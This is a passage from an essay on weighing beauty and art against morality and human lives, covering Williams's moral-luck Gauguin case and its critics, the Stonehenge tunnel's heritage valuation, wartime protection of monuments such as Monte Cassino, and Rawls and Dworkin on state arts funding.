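The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *24.231 Ethics* describe utilitarianism as consequentialism combined with welfarism, and suggest asking which part each of Williams's objections is aimed at. His arguments about integrity and ground projects are aimed at consequentialism. They do not depend on whether the good to be maximised is welfare, beauty or both, so they would apply equally to an impartial reasoner who followed Moore and gave beauty a large weight.

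We can see this by rewriting Jim's story. A vandal has broken into a gallery and is about to burn twenty paintings. Anna, a painter who happens to be there, has never made anything as good as any of them. The vandal offers to spare nineteen if she burns the twentieth herself. Someone who wanted only to maximise beauty would say that she should obviously burn it. Anna may feel that destroying a great painting would go against everything she has lived for, and Williams would tell her to take that feeling seriously. He might also think, as he did about Jim, that she should probably do it. Her commitment to art makes the choice hard, even though burning the painting would leave more beauty in the world.

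Williams's arguments do more to defend people who love beautiful things than to defend the things themselves. They don't rank beauty above welfare, so showing that a cathedral matters more than a hospital would require a different argument.

The protection can still be valuable. Suppose a young cellist could give up music, earn a fortune in finance, and donate enough to save several lives a year. If music makes her want to get up in the morning, Williams gives her a good reason to resist the demand that she abandon it, even if she admits that the other career would do more good. Railton might defend the same choice by arguing that she would be miserable in finance and soon burn out, but his defence would fail if she turned out to enjoy the work. Neither philosopher gives her a reason to keep all her concert fees rather than donate some of them.

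Williams's objection helps Paul much less. Paul has built his life around Renaissance art, so his love of the Mona Lisa is more than a mere preference. But he would still have the rest of Renaissance art and his work as a curator if the painting burned, whereas the visitor's death would end all the visitor's projects, including any that gave him a reason to go on living. Williams thought that even Jim's horror of killing should probably give way to save nineteen people, and it is hard to believe that he would have let Paul's devotion to art justify leaving an unconscious man to die.

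The cellist's case is easier than Paul's partly because she has made no promises to the people her donations might have saved, while an artist who abandons his family to paint, as Williams imagined Gauguin doing, has made promises to the people he leaves.

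## Does great art justify the wrong done to make it?

In "Moral Luck" (1981 version, reproduced by The Information Philosopher), Williams describes a painter who leaves his family to pursue his art. He calls the painter Gauguin but does not limit himself to the facts of the real Gauguin's life. An impartial reasoner would compare the harm to the family with the good the paintings would probably do, and might even tell him to go. Many people would object that he owes more to his wife and children than to strangers who may one day enjoy his pictures. Lang (2018) notes in *Gauguin’s lucky escape* that the case therefore involves not only impartial morality but also the special care we owe to people close to us.

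Williams chose the case because so much in it depends on luck. Some people are born richer or more gifted than others, but on a view he associated with Immanuel Kant, everyone is equally able to act well, and acting well matters more than anything else. He thought this view appeals to us because it offers "solace to a sense of the world's unfairness". *Moral luck*, a phrase he coined, is luck that makes a moral difference, for example to whether a person was justified or how much we should blame him. If moral luck exists, the view is false and the solace it offers is unfounded.

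### A choice that no rule could justify in advance

Williams limits his example to a Gauguin who knows that his family will suffer, and minds, but leaves because he believes that only another life will let him really be a painter. Nobody can foresee whether he has the gift. Williams claims that only success can justify his choice. If he paints great pictures, he will have a basis for thinking that he was justified, whether or not anyone recognises them, but if he turns out to have no great talent, he did the wrong thing and has no such basis.

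Williams considers three moral rules that might have permitted Gauguin's choice beforehand. A rule that great artists may neglect other people's claims is useless to Gauguin because he doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for people who are convinced that they are great artists would reward obstinacy and self-delusion. A rule for people who are *reasonably* convinced seems even worse to Williams, who can't see what would make the conviction reasonable and asks whether Gauguin should "consult professors of art".

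The joke is less damaging than it looks. Teachers and dealers often judge the promise of young painters, and their opinions are evidence even though they are often wrong. An impartial reasoner could also work with probabilities, without asking whether Gauguin's conviction is reasonable. Suppose that leaving would deprive his family of 50 units of good and that a great body of work would add 2,000. If his chance of greatness is one in a hundred, the expected gain is 20 and he should stay. If it is one in twenty, the expected gain is 100 and he should go. Either way, the verdict depends only on his chances when he decides, so his later paintings cannot change it.

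According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, we ordinarily judge whether a decision was rational by what the person had reason to believe at the time. We ask what evidence Gauguin had of his talent, and whether he had reason to believe that his family was holding him back or that the South Seas would help. If he had never painted anything and just felt that he had greatness in him, his reliance on luck would count against him even if he succeeded. People do point to results when they defend what they did, but defending a decision afterwards is different from having been justified in making it.

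Williams had two objections to the utilitarian version of this approach. The first is that utilitarians would seem to rate Gauguin's decision more highly the more popular he became. Someone who followed Moore, and counted the beauty of the pictures as well as the pleasure they give, could avoid that result. Williams's second objection is that a utilitarian asks only whether the benefits arrive, and so ignores how Gauguin might fail.

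### Two ways to fail

Williams wrote that what would prove Gauguin wrong would "not just be that it [his project] failed, but that he failed". If Gauguin is injured on the voyage to Tahiti and can never paint again, his family has suffered for nothing, but the accident doesn't show that he was wrong about himself, and he will never find out whether he was. If he arrives safely, paints for years and produces only mediocre pictures, his failure shows that he was wrong.

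Williams calls the injury an *extrinsic* failure and the lack of talent an *intrinsic* one. Gauguin must avoid both to be justified, but only the intrinsic failure makes him unjustified. The injury leaves him neither justified nor unjustified. The Internet Encyclopedia adds a case of undeserved success, in which an eccentric critic finds a way to make Gauguin's mediocre pictures appeal to people. It suggests that he would presumably be neither justified nor unjustified in this case either.

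Williams's other example has the same structure as Gauguin's but involves no art. Tolstoy's Anna Karenina leaves her husband and son to live with Vronsky. She might have been able to live with the harm to her son if her new life had gone well, but too much depends on the love affair, and it fails. Williams says her hopes were "not just negated, but refuted". If Vronsky had died in an accident, her project would have ended without being discredited. If he had killed himself, the project would have failed intrinsically, though partly because of him.

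Whether Gauguin fails because he breaks his arm or because he can't paint matters much more to him than to his children, who are equally poor either way. Williams could agree, because he was mainly asking what Gauguin can coherently think about his own decision.

### Why the outcome matters to the person who chose

Williams supports his claim with an account of regret. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own will feel a regret that even a passenger in the cab will not, and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily. Williams calls this *agent-regret*. We feel it about what we have done, including what we didn't intend, and Williams thinks it would take "an insane concept of rationality" to rule it out.

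One reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia credits to Brian Rosebury, is that the driver can hardly ever be certain he did everything he could. He could perhaps have driven more slowly, or noticed the child playing by the road. His special regret may come from this doubt, in which case it doesn't show that outcomes can justify decisions. The reply seems incomplete, since a driver cleared by an inquiry on every point would probably still want to do something for the child's parents. But even if agent-regret is perfectly rational, having good reason to feel terrible about an outcome doesn't by itself show that the decision was wrong.

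Gauguin's decision also differs from ordinary ones because it changes the person who will later judge it. Unlike someone who chooses badly at cards, he can't resolve to do better next time, and he can't compare his two possible lives from a neutral position. If he succeeds, he will look back from a life that gets much of its meaning from his success. He may be sorry for what his family went through, but Williams thinks he can't fundamentally regret the choice if he welcomes the life as a painter that it led to. If he fails through lack of talent, his ground project will have proved worthless, and he will have nothing to offset his regret.

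### What does the justifying?

On the most obvious reading, which Lang calls the *non-moral value* reading, Gauguin's paintings are so good that they justify his leaving. This explains why he has to succeed, and why good intentions aren't enough. It also fits Williams's remark that we have "deep and persistent reasons to be grateful" that not everyone respects morality. Anyone who thinks beauty can justify wrongdoing needs this reading, because on it the value of the paintings overrides a father's duty to his children.

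Lang shows that the rest of Williams's essay fits badly with the view that the value of the paintings alone justifies Gauguin. If only the paintings counted, it would make no difference whether an accident or a lack of talent prevented them. Anna's happiness would have given the world no great art, yet Williams treats her as a parallel case. Williams also considers the suggestion that we are simply glad that morality has lost to another value, and answers that this misdescribes our relation to a Gauguin who shares our moral concerns. He does say that Gauguin's success, unlike Anna's, can be "a good for the world", but he is explaining why a spectator has reason to be glad, and it is much less clear that he thinks the same good justifies Gauguin. Lang allows that the value of the art might still be part of the explanation.

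Susan Mendus proposed a version of the first reading that doesn't depend on luck. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she argued that art competes with morality for supremacy, and that even a failed Gauguin "has reason to think it worthwhile to have tried". Mendus claims only that the attempt was worthwhile, and an attempt can be worthwhile for the person who makes it but unjustifiable to the people it harms. If being worthwhile were enough to justify the attempt, every bad painter who deserted his children for the sake of art would be justified too.

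On Lang's second reading, *self-realisation* justifies Gauguin, because he has become the person he most deeply wanted to be, as Anna might have if she had found happiness with Vronsky. This connects the essay with Williams's arguments about integrity, but it makes success too easy. Lang imagines a second Gauguin who wants to spend his days painting and does not care whether the results are any good. He can realise himself without running any risk, so his justification no longer depends on luck. The reading also gives beauty no special role, because a man who left his children to sail round the world might realise himself just as fully.

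The third reading is *absence of regret*. In a refined version, Gauguin is justified because he succeeds and, as a result, does not regret his decision. This is closer to what Williams wrote, and it explains why the talented and untalented Gauguins look back so differently. But a lack of regret is poor evidence that a decision was right. Lang cites R. Jay Wallace's discussion of a case from Parfit, in which a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby whose life will be hard because she is so young. She can predict that she will love him and be unable to regret having had him. It doesn't follow that she would be right to have a child at fourteen, even though luck plays no part in her case.

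Lang tries to improve the third reading by giving more weight to the change in Gauguin's outlook. When Gauguin leaves, he sees the harm to his family as a serious moral problem. Success then gives him a new point of view from which he can endorse what he did, although he can still remember and feel the force of the old one. Lang thinks this is the most refined reading the essay allows, but he doubts it succeeds. He imagines a third Gauguin whose pictures come to very little and who is bitterly disappointed, but who later decides the journey was worth it anyway and loses his regrets. This Gauguin's outlook has changed too, but hardly anyone would say the change has justified him. A defender of morality can also describe the successful Gauguin as someone who has simply stopped caring as he once did, and Lang finds nothing in Williams's argument that clearly rules this out.

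So Williams's text conflicts most with the reading on which beauty could override morality. On the other two readings, Gauguin is justified by how his life has gone for him, and his great paintings matter because they happened to be what he was living for.

### Nagel's reply

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel replied to Williams at the symposium for which both wrote. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) agrees that luck affects our moral judgments but denies that Gauguin's case shows this. His own examples are more ordinary, such as a parent who has carelessly left the bath running with a baby in it. As she rushes upstairs, she knows that if the baby has drowned she has done something awful, and that otherwise she has merely been careless. The moral judgment depends on luck, but anyone can say in advance what it will be for each outcome.

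Nagel argues that if success justified Gauguin morally, it would already have been true when he left his family that leaving would be justified if he became a great painter and unforgivable if he did not. His wife could make this judgment as easily as he could. But Williams says that Gauguin may be unable to justify himself to the people he has hurt. Nagel thinks this shows only that Gauguin's most basic feelings about his life need not be moral.

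Williams answered that a justification can be genuine even if it leaves some people with grounds for complaint. A politician may cheat or injure some people to achieve something the rest of us have good reason to approve of. The victims' complaints remain justified, and Williams thought it patronising to tell them that they are too closely involved to see the whole picture. They can decide for themselves how far to accept a point of view from which their injury was worth it. Likewise, Gauguin's success gives him no right to demand that his family accept his justification.

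This describes politics well, but Williams admits that Gauguin's case differs, because the aims that justify a politician may themselves be moral. He ends by suggesting that perhaps Gauguin's justification is not a moral one. In a later postscript, which Lang quotes, Williams asks what comfort it would be to someone to learn that the people who hate and despise him are not making a *moral* judgment. Lang uses this question against Williams, arguing that if it matters so little whether a judgment is called moral, it is hard to see what Gauguin gains from a justification that answers none of his family's complaints.

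One of Williams's own examples makes those complaints look stronger. A trustee may not gamble with money that belongs to children, even if any winnings will certainly go to the children, and winning does not remove the objection. Williams uses the trustee to show how taking risks for other people differs from taking them for oneself. But Gauguin is also risking something that belongs to his children, since they are entitled to his support, and most of what he might win will go to himself and to people who like paintings. A defense of Gauguin therefore has to explain why winning would excuse him when it does not excuse the trustee.

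### Admiring the painter

Perhaps we should look at Gauguin's character. Michael Slote argued in *Goods and Virtues* (1983) that a character trait can be both immoral and admirable. Piper (1986) writes in *Review of Michael Slote's Goods and Virtues* that Slote aimed to show that some admirable traits inherently dispose people to act wrongly, and that his main example was Gauguin's devotion to art. She presumes he meant the example to persuade us independently of the extraordinary value we give to the paintings.

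Baron (1986), in *On Admirable Immorality*, concluded that Slote had given no reason to accept either this thesis or his rejection of overridingness. As she states it, the thesis requires the admirable trait to be *conceptually* inseparable from a tendency to do what we think immoral. But a painter with no family could have Gauguin's passion and stamina without wronging anyone, so those qualities seem to be separable from the harm they caused.

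Slote could reply that a passion that would have given way to the needs of five children is weaker, and that we admire Gauguin's because it would not give way to anything. To test this, suppose there are two equally talented and hardworking painters. One would stop painting if his children were going hungry, and the other would not. Many of us would admire the first painter at least as much. If so, we admire the hard work and the daring, and we put up with the ruthlessness because it came with them. Owen Flanagan also opposed Slote, in "Admirable Immorality and Admirable Imperfection" (1986). The second half of his title refers to a more modest idea, that a person can be admirable without being morally perfect.

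Even if Slote is right about our admiration, it would not follow that Gauguin had most reason to leave. We can admire a jewel thief's nerve and still think he had much better reason not to steal. The argument would also give little support to the idea that beauty can justify wrongdoing. If the trait is admirable whatever the paintings are worth, a Gauguin with no talent has it too, and so might a polar explorer who abandons his family to reach the Pole.

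### The Gauguin who lived

The real Gauguin made in stages what Williams describes as a single choice. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* says he abandoned his wife and five children in 1885 to pursue painting, and moved to the South Seas only later. Callcut (2018), in *What are we?*, reports that Susan Wolf, who wrote "Moral Saints", asked why Gauguin should have needed to leave France and abandon his family to express himself as a painter. She thought that describing the choice this way should make us suspect "inauthenticity or self-indulgence or both".

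Williams can stipulate that his invented painter has no other way to develop his gift, but his argument depends on that stipulation. If Gauguin could have painted equally well in Paris while supporting his children, the value of the pictures would not justify deserting the children, because he could have made the pictures without leaving. Someone who applies the argument to his own life has to show that his art requires him to leave, and he has a strong motive to believe that it does.

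Gauguin's conduct in Polynesia was worse. Callcut writes that he abused young Polynesian girls and knowingly infected them with syphilis, and that the people in his most famous paintings are his victims. Callcut cites no evidence for the syphilis claim, but the abuse would be a grave wrong without it. Williams does not discuss this, and his argument does not seem to cover it. His argument is about a gamble that looks very different depending on whether the painter has talent, but abusing a girl is the same act however talented the man is. Nagel thinks that success can sometimes justify a violent revolution, but he also writes that some things are so bad in themselves that "no results can make them all right".

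The history therefore barely changes the argument about the desertion, but it makes Gauguin a misleading example. Readers who know the paintings already admire them, while the story doesn't name or describe the family he abandoned. Callcut connects this with what the philosopher Kate Manne calls "himpathy", excessive sympathy for a man over the woman he has wronged. To check for it, we can imagine that Gauguin's wife, Mette, had left him with five small children to paint in Tahiti, and had produced the same pictures. Anyone who judges her more harshly than him cannot be relying only on the value of the art.

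Callcut also suggests that Gauguin's life may have ruined his art. Learning who the girls were does not change the colours or the composition, so in the narrow sense the paintings may be as beautiful as before. But if artistic value includes moral insight, a picture that invites us to enjoy looking at a girl whom the painter was abusing may be a worse work of art because it does so. The wrong would then have reduced the artistic value that was supposed to make up for it.

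### Being glad of the paintings

Williams says that if Gauguin succeeds, a spectator has reason to be glad of it, and "hence that he tried". This inference is doubtful. Christopher Wren built the present St Paul's Cathedral after the Great Fire of 1666 wrecked the old one. We can be glad that Wren's cathedral exists without being glad that London burned. If an architect had started the fire to win the commission, we could still admire his dome, but we would want him in prison. As the Internet Encyclopedia says of Gauguin, our gratitude may not show whether it is better that he acted as he did.

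The case gives more support to the No regret claim about the burning museum. A successful Gauguin could admit that he wronged his family, accept their anger, and still be unable to wish his life's work away. Paul has less to appeal to, because he didn't paint the Mona Lisa and his choice didn't test any gift of his. Everybody already knew how good the painting was, so he can't use its greatness to show that he was right about something others couldn't have known.

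Even if success could justify Gauguin's choice afterwards, it could not help him make it. Suppose a thousand painters leave their families, each convinced of his own genius, and one turns out to be great. Museums hang his pictures and philosophers discuss his choice, but nobody has heard of the other 999, whose families suffered just as much. When he left, the great painter may have had no better evidence of his talent than the others had of theirs. If we think only about him, we will greatly overestimate how often such a choice turns out well.

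When one of the thousand asks a friend for advice, she can ask how good his pictures are now and what people who know about painting think of them. She can also ask whether he could paint in the evenings, send money home, or wait until his youngest child has grown up. Telling him to go if he is going to be great would not help him, but he can answer most of these questions before he leaves, and the answers matter to his family whether or not he has genius.

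## How do governments and armies weigh beauty against money and lives?

A transport minister spends other people's money and a general risks other people's lives, so both need a policy they can defend to those people, whereas a painter thinking of leaving his family can decide for himself. The British government once put a price on the landscape around Stonehenge. Armies have agreed to protect monuments unless lives or victory are at stake. Some political philosophers doubt that a state may promote beauty for its own sake.

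### The price of moving a road

Stonehenge, a prehistoric stone circle in Wiltshire, stands near the A303, a congested main road to the South West of England. In 2014 the government committed to putting the road in a tunnel where it passes the stones. *Improving the A303 between Amesbury and Berwick Down* (2019), a report by Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, put the likely cost at £1.5 billion to £2.4 billion. Widening the road on the surface would have cost much less.

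British officials judge a road scheme partly by its benefit-cost ratio. They put a money value on faster journeys, fewer accidents and other effects, subtract a value for harms such as greenhouse gases, and divide the result by the cost. By this method, the tunnel would have returned 31p for every £1 spent. Highways England, the state-owned company that wanted to build it, then added a value for heritage, which raised the return to £1.15.

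| Stonehenge tunnel | £ million (2010 prices, discounted) |
|---|---|
| Transport and economic benefits | 353 |
| Heritage benefit to visitors | 18 |
| Heritage benefit to road users | 37 |
| Heritage benefit to the general population | 900 |
| All benefits (rounded) | 1,307 |
| Cost | 1,136 |

The heritage figures came from a survey. According to TransportXtra's *Stonehenge and the billion pound stated preference survey*, a consultancy called Simetrica asked visitors and members of the public how much extra tax they would pay, for three years, to "remove the road". They chose from a set of amounts on a card. Economists call this method *contingent valuation*, and the most that a person would give up for a benefit is their *willingness to pay*. In its simplest form, the calculation is

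H = Σ N(*g*) × w(*g*)

where H is the heritage benefit, N(*g*) is the number of people in group *g*, and w(*g*) is the average amount that each would pay in total. For a sense of scale, £900 million shared among about 27 million British households is £33 each, or £11 a year for three years.

The Art Newspaper (1999) explained why English Heritage, which ran the site, had wanted an earlier survey of this kind. People readily agree that a landscape matters, but they have to consider what they would sacrifice for it when the question is about their taxes. Leaving heritage out of the calculation would have given the landscape a value of zero.

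### What the survey measured

Visitors and road users account for only £55 million of the £955 million. The rest comes from the general population, many of whom seldom go near the stones. Economists call this benefit *non-use value*. It is based on people's preferences, so it doesn't support Moore's view that beauty could matter with nobody there to see it. If everyone stopped caring about Stonehenge, the benefit would fall to zero, even if the landscape stayed just as beautiful. The calculation has no separate term for beauty, and so no equivalent of the weight *k* in the earlier formula.

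Some welfarists would object that the survey counts too much. If wellbeing consists only of experiences, a woman in Aberdeen who never notices whether the road has gone is no better off without it, so her £33 does not measure a benefit to her.

Some people may have offered money for quiet, for archaeology, for a place that Druids hold sacred, or out of national pride, rather than for beauty. People might offer a similar sum for a drab burial mound of the same age. Drivers on the A303 also get a free view of the stones, which the tunnel would have taken away, yet the appraisal still included a heritage benefit of £37 million for road users.

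The result also depends on who answers and how much they earn. Suppose a barrister would pay £60 for the landscape and a cleaner £6, and these are equal sacrifices. The survey counts the barrister's preference ten times as heavily. Someone who gives equal weight to equal goods would have to correct for this. A question about British taxes leaves out foreigners who love Stonehenge, and nobody can survey the people who will be alive in two hundred years.

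Officials at the Department for Transport suspected that people offer more in a survey than they would really pay. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared the two and found that the typical hypothetical offer was 1.35 times the real one. If the Stonehenge survey had the same bias, the heritage benefit would be about £707 million and the tunnel would return only 93p for every £1. An 18% fall in the heritage figure would be enough to push the costs above the benefits. Highways England tested its figure under different assumptions, and the department accepted it, but the National Audit Office still considered it "inherently uncertain".

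People may also offer almost the same amount of money to protect very different numbers of things. In an experiment that William Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993, people offered an average of about $80 to save 2,000 birds from ponds of waste oil, $78 to save 20,000, and $88 to save 200,000. Perhaps they were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. If the people surveyed about Stonehenge were doing the same, their answers could not help anyone choose between a short tunnel and a long one. The choice mattered because both ends of the planned tunnel lay inside the World Heritage Site. After recommendations from UNESCO, Highways England considered a tunnel 4 kilometres longer, with both ends outside the site. It would have cost about £1.2 billion more, and the company rejected it as unaffordable and unlikely to add much heritage benefit.

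Critics complained that the survey had valued a different scheme. TransportXtra points out that the question about removing the road did not match the actual plan, and that the appraisal subtracted nothing for damage done by the tunnel entrances and cuttings. In *Presentation by Professor Phil Goodwin*, a talk on the website of a group that campaigned against the tunnel, Goodwin imagined asking people again after telling them what the official planning examiners, who had recommended refusing permission, had found. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*, a questioner similarly cited "significant harm" to the site and asked whether anyone had re-run the survey. If well-informed people would have paid to stop the tunnel, part of the £955 million should have been counted as a cost.

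### The end of the scheme

The government approved the tunnel in November 2020, but the High Court overturned the approval the following July. According to TRT World's *UK court rejects govt plans for Stonehenge road tunnel*, it did so because the minister did not have enough material to assess the effect on individual parts of the site and had not properly considered the alternatives, including the longer tunnel. The court did not rule on whether the tunnel was a good idea. The government approved it again in July 2023, and a new government cancelled it a year later. The Department for Transport's *Revocation of the A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Development Consent Order 2023* (2026) then withdrew planning permission. The project had cost £179.2 million by the time it stopped, according to McShane's *Stonehenge tunnel plan officially scrapped*.

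The government cancelled the tunnel because it did not have the money. In its consultation, 181 of the 236 responses supported withdrawing permission, and some of these argued that the tunnel would have harmed the site irreversibly. But the Department for Transport did not rely on that argument. Its four main reasons for withdrawing permission were that nobody was going to fund the scheme, priorities had changed, landowners faced uncertainty, and the land could be put to other uses.

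An impartial reasoner could accept that a return of £1.15 for every £1 was not enough to save the tunnel. A government that cannot afford every worthwhile project has to compare them, and an early official estimate for the whole road programme had suggested a return of £7 for every £1. A promise is harder to include in the comparison. The Department for Transport's *A303 Amesbury to Berwick Down Highways England accounting officer assessment September 2019* (2019) notes that the UK had already made a commitment, linked to UNESCO, to remove the road from around the stones, but the table of costs and benefits does not include the value of keeping that commitment.

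### Eisenhower's order

On 29 December 1943, General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in the Mediterranean, wrote to his commanders that soldiers should respect Italy's historic buildings "so far as war allows". If the choice was between a famous building and Allied soldiers, he wrote, "our men's lives count infinitely more and the buildings must go". But he warned that officers sometimes spoke of military necessity when they meant "military convenience", and he did not want talk of necessity to hide slackness or indifference.

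The order gives soldiers' lives lexical priority over monuments, and monuments priority over convenience. A colonel may shell a bell tower if there is a machine gun in it, but he may not use a frescoed refectory as a garage merely for convenience. Many cases fall between these two, because convenience affects survival. Men who sleep in a dry palace catch pneumonia less often than men in tents, and a column that avoids an old bridge may spend another hour within range of enemy guns. Under strict lexical priority, even the smallest such risk would outweigh any monument, so Eisenhower evidently expected his officers to ignore small risks, which in practice gives monuments some weight against soldiers' lives.

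He also wrote only about "our" men. An impartial reasoner would give the same weight to the lives of Italian civilians and German soldiers.

### The bombing of Monte Cassino

Seven weeks later, on 15 February 1944, more than 200 Allied bombers destroyed the abbey of Monte Cassino, which Saint Benedict had founded in the sixth century. It stood on a hill above the road to Rome, in the middle of the German defensive line, and earlier attacks there had failed with heavy losses. Francis Tuker, whose Indian division was due to attack next, wanted the abbey destroyed first. He argued that it didn't matter whether the Germans were already inside, because they would use its massive walls as soon as the fighting reached them. Mark Clark, the American general commanding the army there, opposed the bombing, but his British superior, Harold Alexander, approved it.

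The Germans had not occupied the building. Their paratroopers moved into the rubble afterwards and found good cover there, and the Allies did not take the hill until May. Clark later wrote that the bombing had been a mistake. The decision may still have been reasonable on the evidence available, especially since Tuker's argument did not depend on Germans being in the abbey.

Hundreds of refugees were sheltering in the abbey at Monte Cassino when the Allies bombed it, so the choice was not simply between art and soldiers' lives, as people often describe it. Allied aircraft had dropped leaflets telling the refugees to leave, but the bombs still killed perhaps 200 or more of them. If the commanders had expected the bombing to save 100 soldiers and kill 200 civilians, an impartial reasoner would have refused to order it even if they gave the architecture no weight. The case tests the value of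 beauty only if we imagine that the abbey was empty and that bombing it really would have saved soldiers. On Eisenhower's ranking, the commanders would then have to destroy the abbey even if doing so saved only one soldier.

Much of what the abbey contained survived because German officers and the monks had moved most of its library and archive to Rome the previous autumn. They did not have to weigh beauty against lives to do so.

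### Military necessity

After the war, governments turned a similar idea into law. Countries that join the 1954 Hague Convention agree not to attack important monuments, artworks and libraries, and not to use them in ways that invite attack. They may waive these duties only where "military necessity imperatively requires such a waiver". For sites under special protection, only an officer who commands at least a division can declare an attack unavoidable.

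The waiver places beauty below military success, which is not the same as placing it below human life. An army may need to take a hill to win a battle, even though taking it will kill more people than leaving it alone. On a strict reading, the Convention may also forbid attacking a monument when the attack would slightly reduce casualties but the army could win without it.

A 1999 protocol narrowed the waiver. Armies bound by it may attack a cultural site only if the site has become a military objective "by its function" and no feasible alternative would give a similar advantage. Tuker's case for bombing the abbey would fit these conditions badly, because it relied on what the Germans would do later. There may also have been an alternative. Alphonse Juin, who commanded the French troops in the area, wanted to go round the German position through the mountains. If his plan had been more dangerous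 for the soldiers, a commander applying the protocol would have had to decide how much extra danger makes an alternative unfeasible. That would have meant weighing a building against lives, although the protocol does not describe the decision that way.

### May anyone risk lives for old stones?

When Islamic State destroyed ancient monuments in Syria and Iraq, Thomas Weiss and Nina Connelly proposed that other countries should be able to protect heritage by force. They modelled their proposal on the "responsibility to protect", the international doctrine on preventing genocide and similar crimes. Frowe and Matravers replied in *Conflict and Cultural Heritage* (2019) that the proposal combines two arguments that we should assess separately. An *extrinsic* justification treats protecting heritage as a means to another end, such as preventing genocide. An *intrinsic* justification relies on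 the value of heritage in people's lives. This use of "intrinsic" is looser than Moore's, since it would not justify protecting a temple that made no difference to anyone.

The extrinsic argument needs evidence that attacks on heritage usually lead to genocide, not just that genocides usually begin with such attacks. Frowe and Matravers give the example of Amy, who always drives when she goes to her favourite out-of-town restaurant. Seeing her in her car is not good evidence that she is going there. Protesters in South Africa defaced statues of Cecil Rhodes, and no genocide followed. The argument also needs evidence that guarding the monuments would prevent the killing. If both links were reliable, the existing doctrine would already permit intervention without a new one for heritage.

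Matthes (2018), in *Saving Lives or Saving Stones?*, examines the popular claim that protecting people and protecting heritage are inseparable. The claim is attractive because it suggests that nobody will have to choose between them. It fits the real Monte Cassino, where sparing the abbey would have spared the refugees, but not the imaginary empty abbey.

If we do have to choose between protecting heritage and protecting people, the case for heritage must rest on its intrinsic value, and Frowe and Matravers think that argument is much harder to make. Its defender must show that we may deliberately harm people who are attacking a monument, and that we may expose innocent bystanders to harm as a side effect. This requires a way to compare damage to heritage with harm to people, and so a way to judge how valuable a particular monument is.

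Governments do weigh heritage against lives, although Trebuchet's *Should we risk lives to save cultural heritage?* reports that Matravers began a 2018 lecture with the view that no artefact, whatever its worth, compares with the loss of one human life. British transport officials value preventing one death at roughly £2 million, so the £955 million heritage benefit of the Stonehenge tunnel was equivalent to preventing nearly 500 deaths. The tunnel's accident savings came to £4 million. No minister would approve a tunnel that was certain to kill 500 people, but money spent on a landscape cannot also be spent on safer roads. The people who offered a few pounds a year for a quieter Stonehenge were probably not thinking about road deaths at all, so their offers are weak evidence that the public would accept hundreds of deaths for it.

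In *Stones and Lives* (2024), Frowe and Matravers later took a position between refusing to weigh monuments against lives and treating monuments as sacred. They argue that heritage is one of many goods that help people's lives go well. It has no special moral status, and we have to balance it against the other goods, including life itself. People accept small risks for concerts and holidays, so it would be odd if they could never accept one for a museum. If 1,000 soldiers guard a museum for a month and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed, the expected loss is a tenth of a life, which many people might accept to save a great collection.

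An impartial calculation gives the same result whether the people at risk are soldiers who have agreed to it or families next door whom nobody has consulted. Many of us would think that the soldiers' agreement makes a difference. So even if soldiers may clearly run the risk, whether bystanders may be exposed to it is a separate question. A similar choice arises after a war. Frowe and Matravers, in *Compensation for Damaged Heritage*, ask whether scarce money may go to people who have lost heritage while others still lack more basic things.

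In "Territorial Sovereignty and Humankind's Common Heritage" (2021), Cécile Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, treats the preservation of certain landmarks as a matter of justice, something people owe one another and not just something many of them want. On this view, a government that bulldozed Stonehenge would wrong people in other countries too, and could not justify doing so by showing that its own citizens preferred a wider road. The view has an advantage over willingness to pay, which makes a monument's value depend on how rich its admirers are.

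Even if people have a claim of justice to heritage, other claims may be stronger. A family living beside a temple has a claim not to be killed, which is surely stronger than a stranger's claim that the temple be preserved. In peacetime, however, Fabre's approach may protect heritage better than Frowe and Matravers's does. If people are owed heritage, a government needs a better reason to give some of it up than getting slightly more of another good, which would be reason enough if heritage were only one good among many.

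Matthes also examines the idea, endorsed in the preamble to the Hague Convention, that the heritage of any people belongs to all humankind. This idea can work against the people who live nearest a heritage site. Thousands of admirers abroad may want soldiers to defend a temple, while the few hundred people in the village below it would be caught in the fighting.

### Rawls and the taxpayer who dislikes opera

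Road planners and generals tend to assume that a state may care about beauty, but the American philosopher John Rawls denied that it may spend taxes on art simply because art is valuable in itself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asks which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth, religion or tastes. One candidate is the *principle of perfection*, which directs society to promote human excellence in art, science and culture. Excellence is the only consideration in the strict version, which Rawls associates with Nietzsche, and one of several in the moderate version.

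Rawls argues that people would reject the strict version because any of them might have to sacrifice liberty or income for someone else's achievements, just as they would reject an official religion that might not be theirs. The moderate version is less dangerous, but they have no agreed standard of excellence and cannot predict what they would lose under it. Rawls therefore opposed justifying subsidies for opera and theatre "on the grounds that these institutions are intrinsically valuable" if the subsidies come at significant expense to people who receive no compensating benefit.

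Rawls would let the state support the arts if doing so helps to secure equal liberties and serves the long-term interests of the worst off. The state may also arrange for people to buy something together, provided that nearly all of them accept how the cost will be shared. Suppose that an opera house costs 1,000 units in a town of 100 people, and that twenty of them would each get 100 units of benefit from it while the other eighty would get none. The total benefit is 2,000 units, so the project has a benefit-cost ratio of 2. If everyone paid an equal tax of 10 units, however, the eighty would each lose 10 units, and Rawls would let them refuse. Everybody could agree if the twenty opera lovers paid 50 units each, but an opera lover could avoid paying by pretending to dislike opera.

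Rawls's objection therefore applies to willingness to pay as well as to perfectionism. Even if a survey shows that people would together pay enough to cover a scheme's cost, it does not follow that those who care nothing for it should have to contribute. Rawls later made some room for projects like the one at Stonehenge, allowing that citizens might vote to spend public money on preserving natural beauty as long as no question of basic justice was at stake.

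### Dworkin's cultural structure

Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher, agreed with Rawls that a state should not decide which ways of life are best, but in "Can a Liberal State Support Art?" (1985) he tried to justify arts subsidies. He began with the economist's view that a community should have the art its members would choose to pay for. On that view, opera might qualify for support because it influences musicals and film scores that many more people enjoy. But nobody can calculate what these effects are worth, because the culture people grow up in shapes what they want. If opera disappeared, later generations would not miss it, so they would offer nothing to bring it back.

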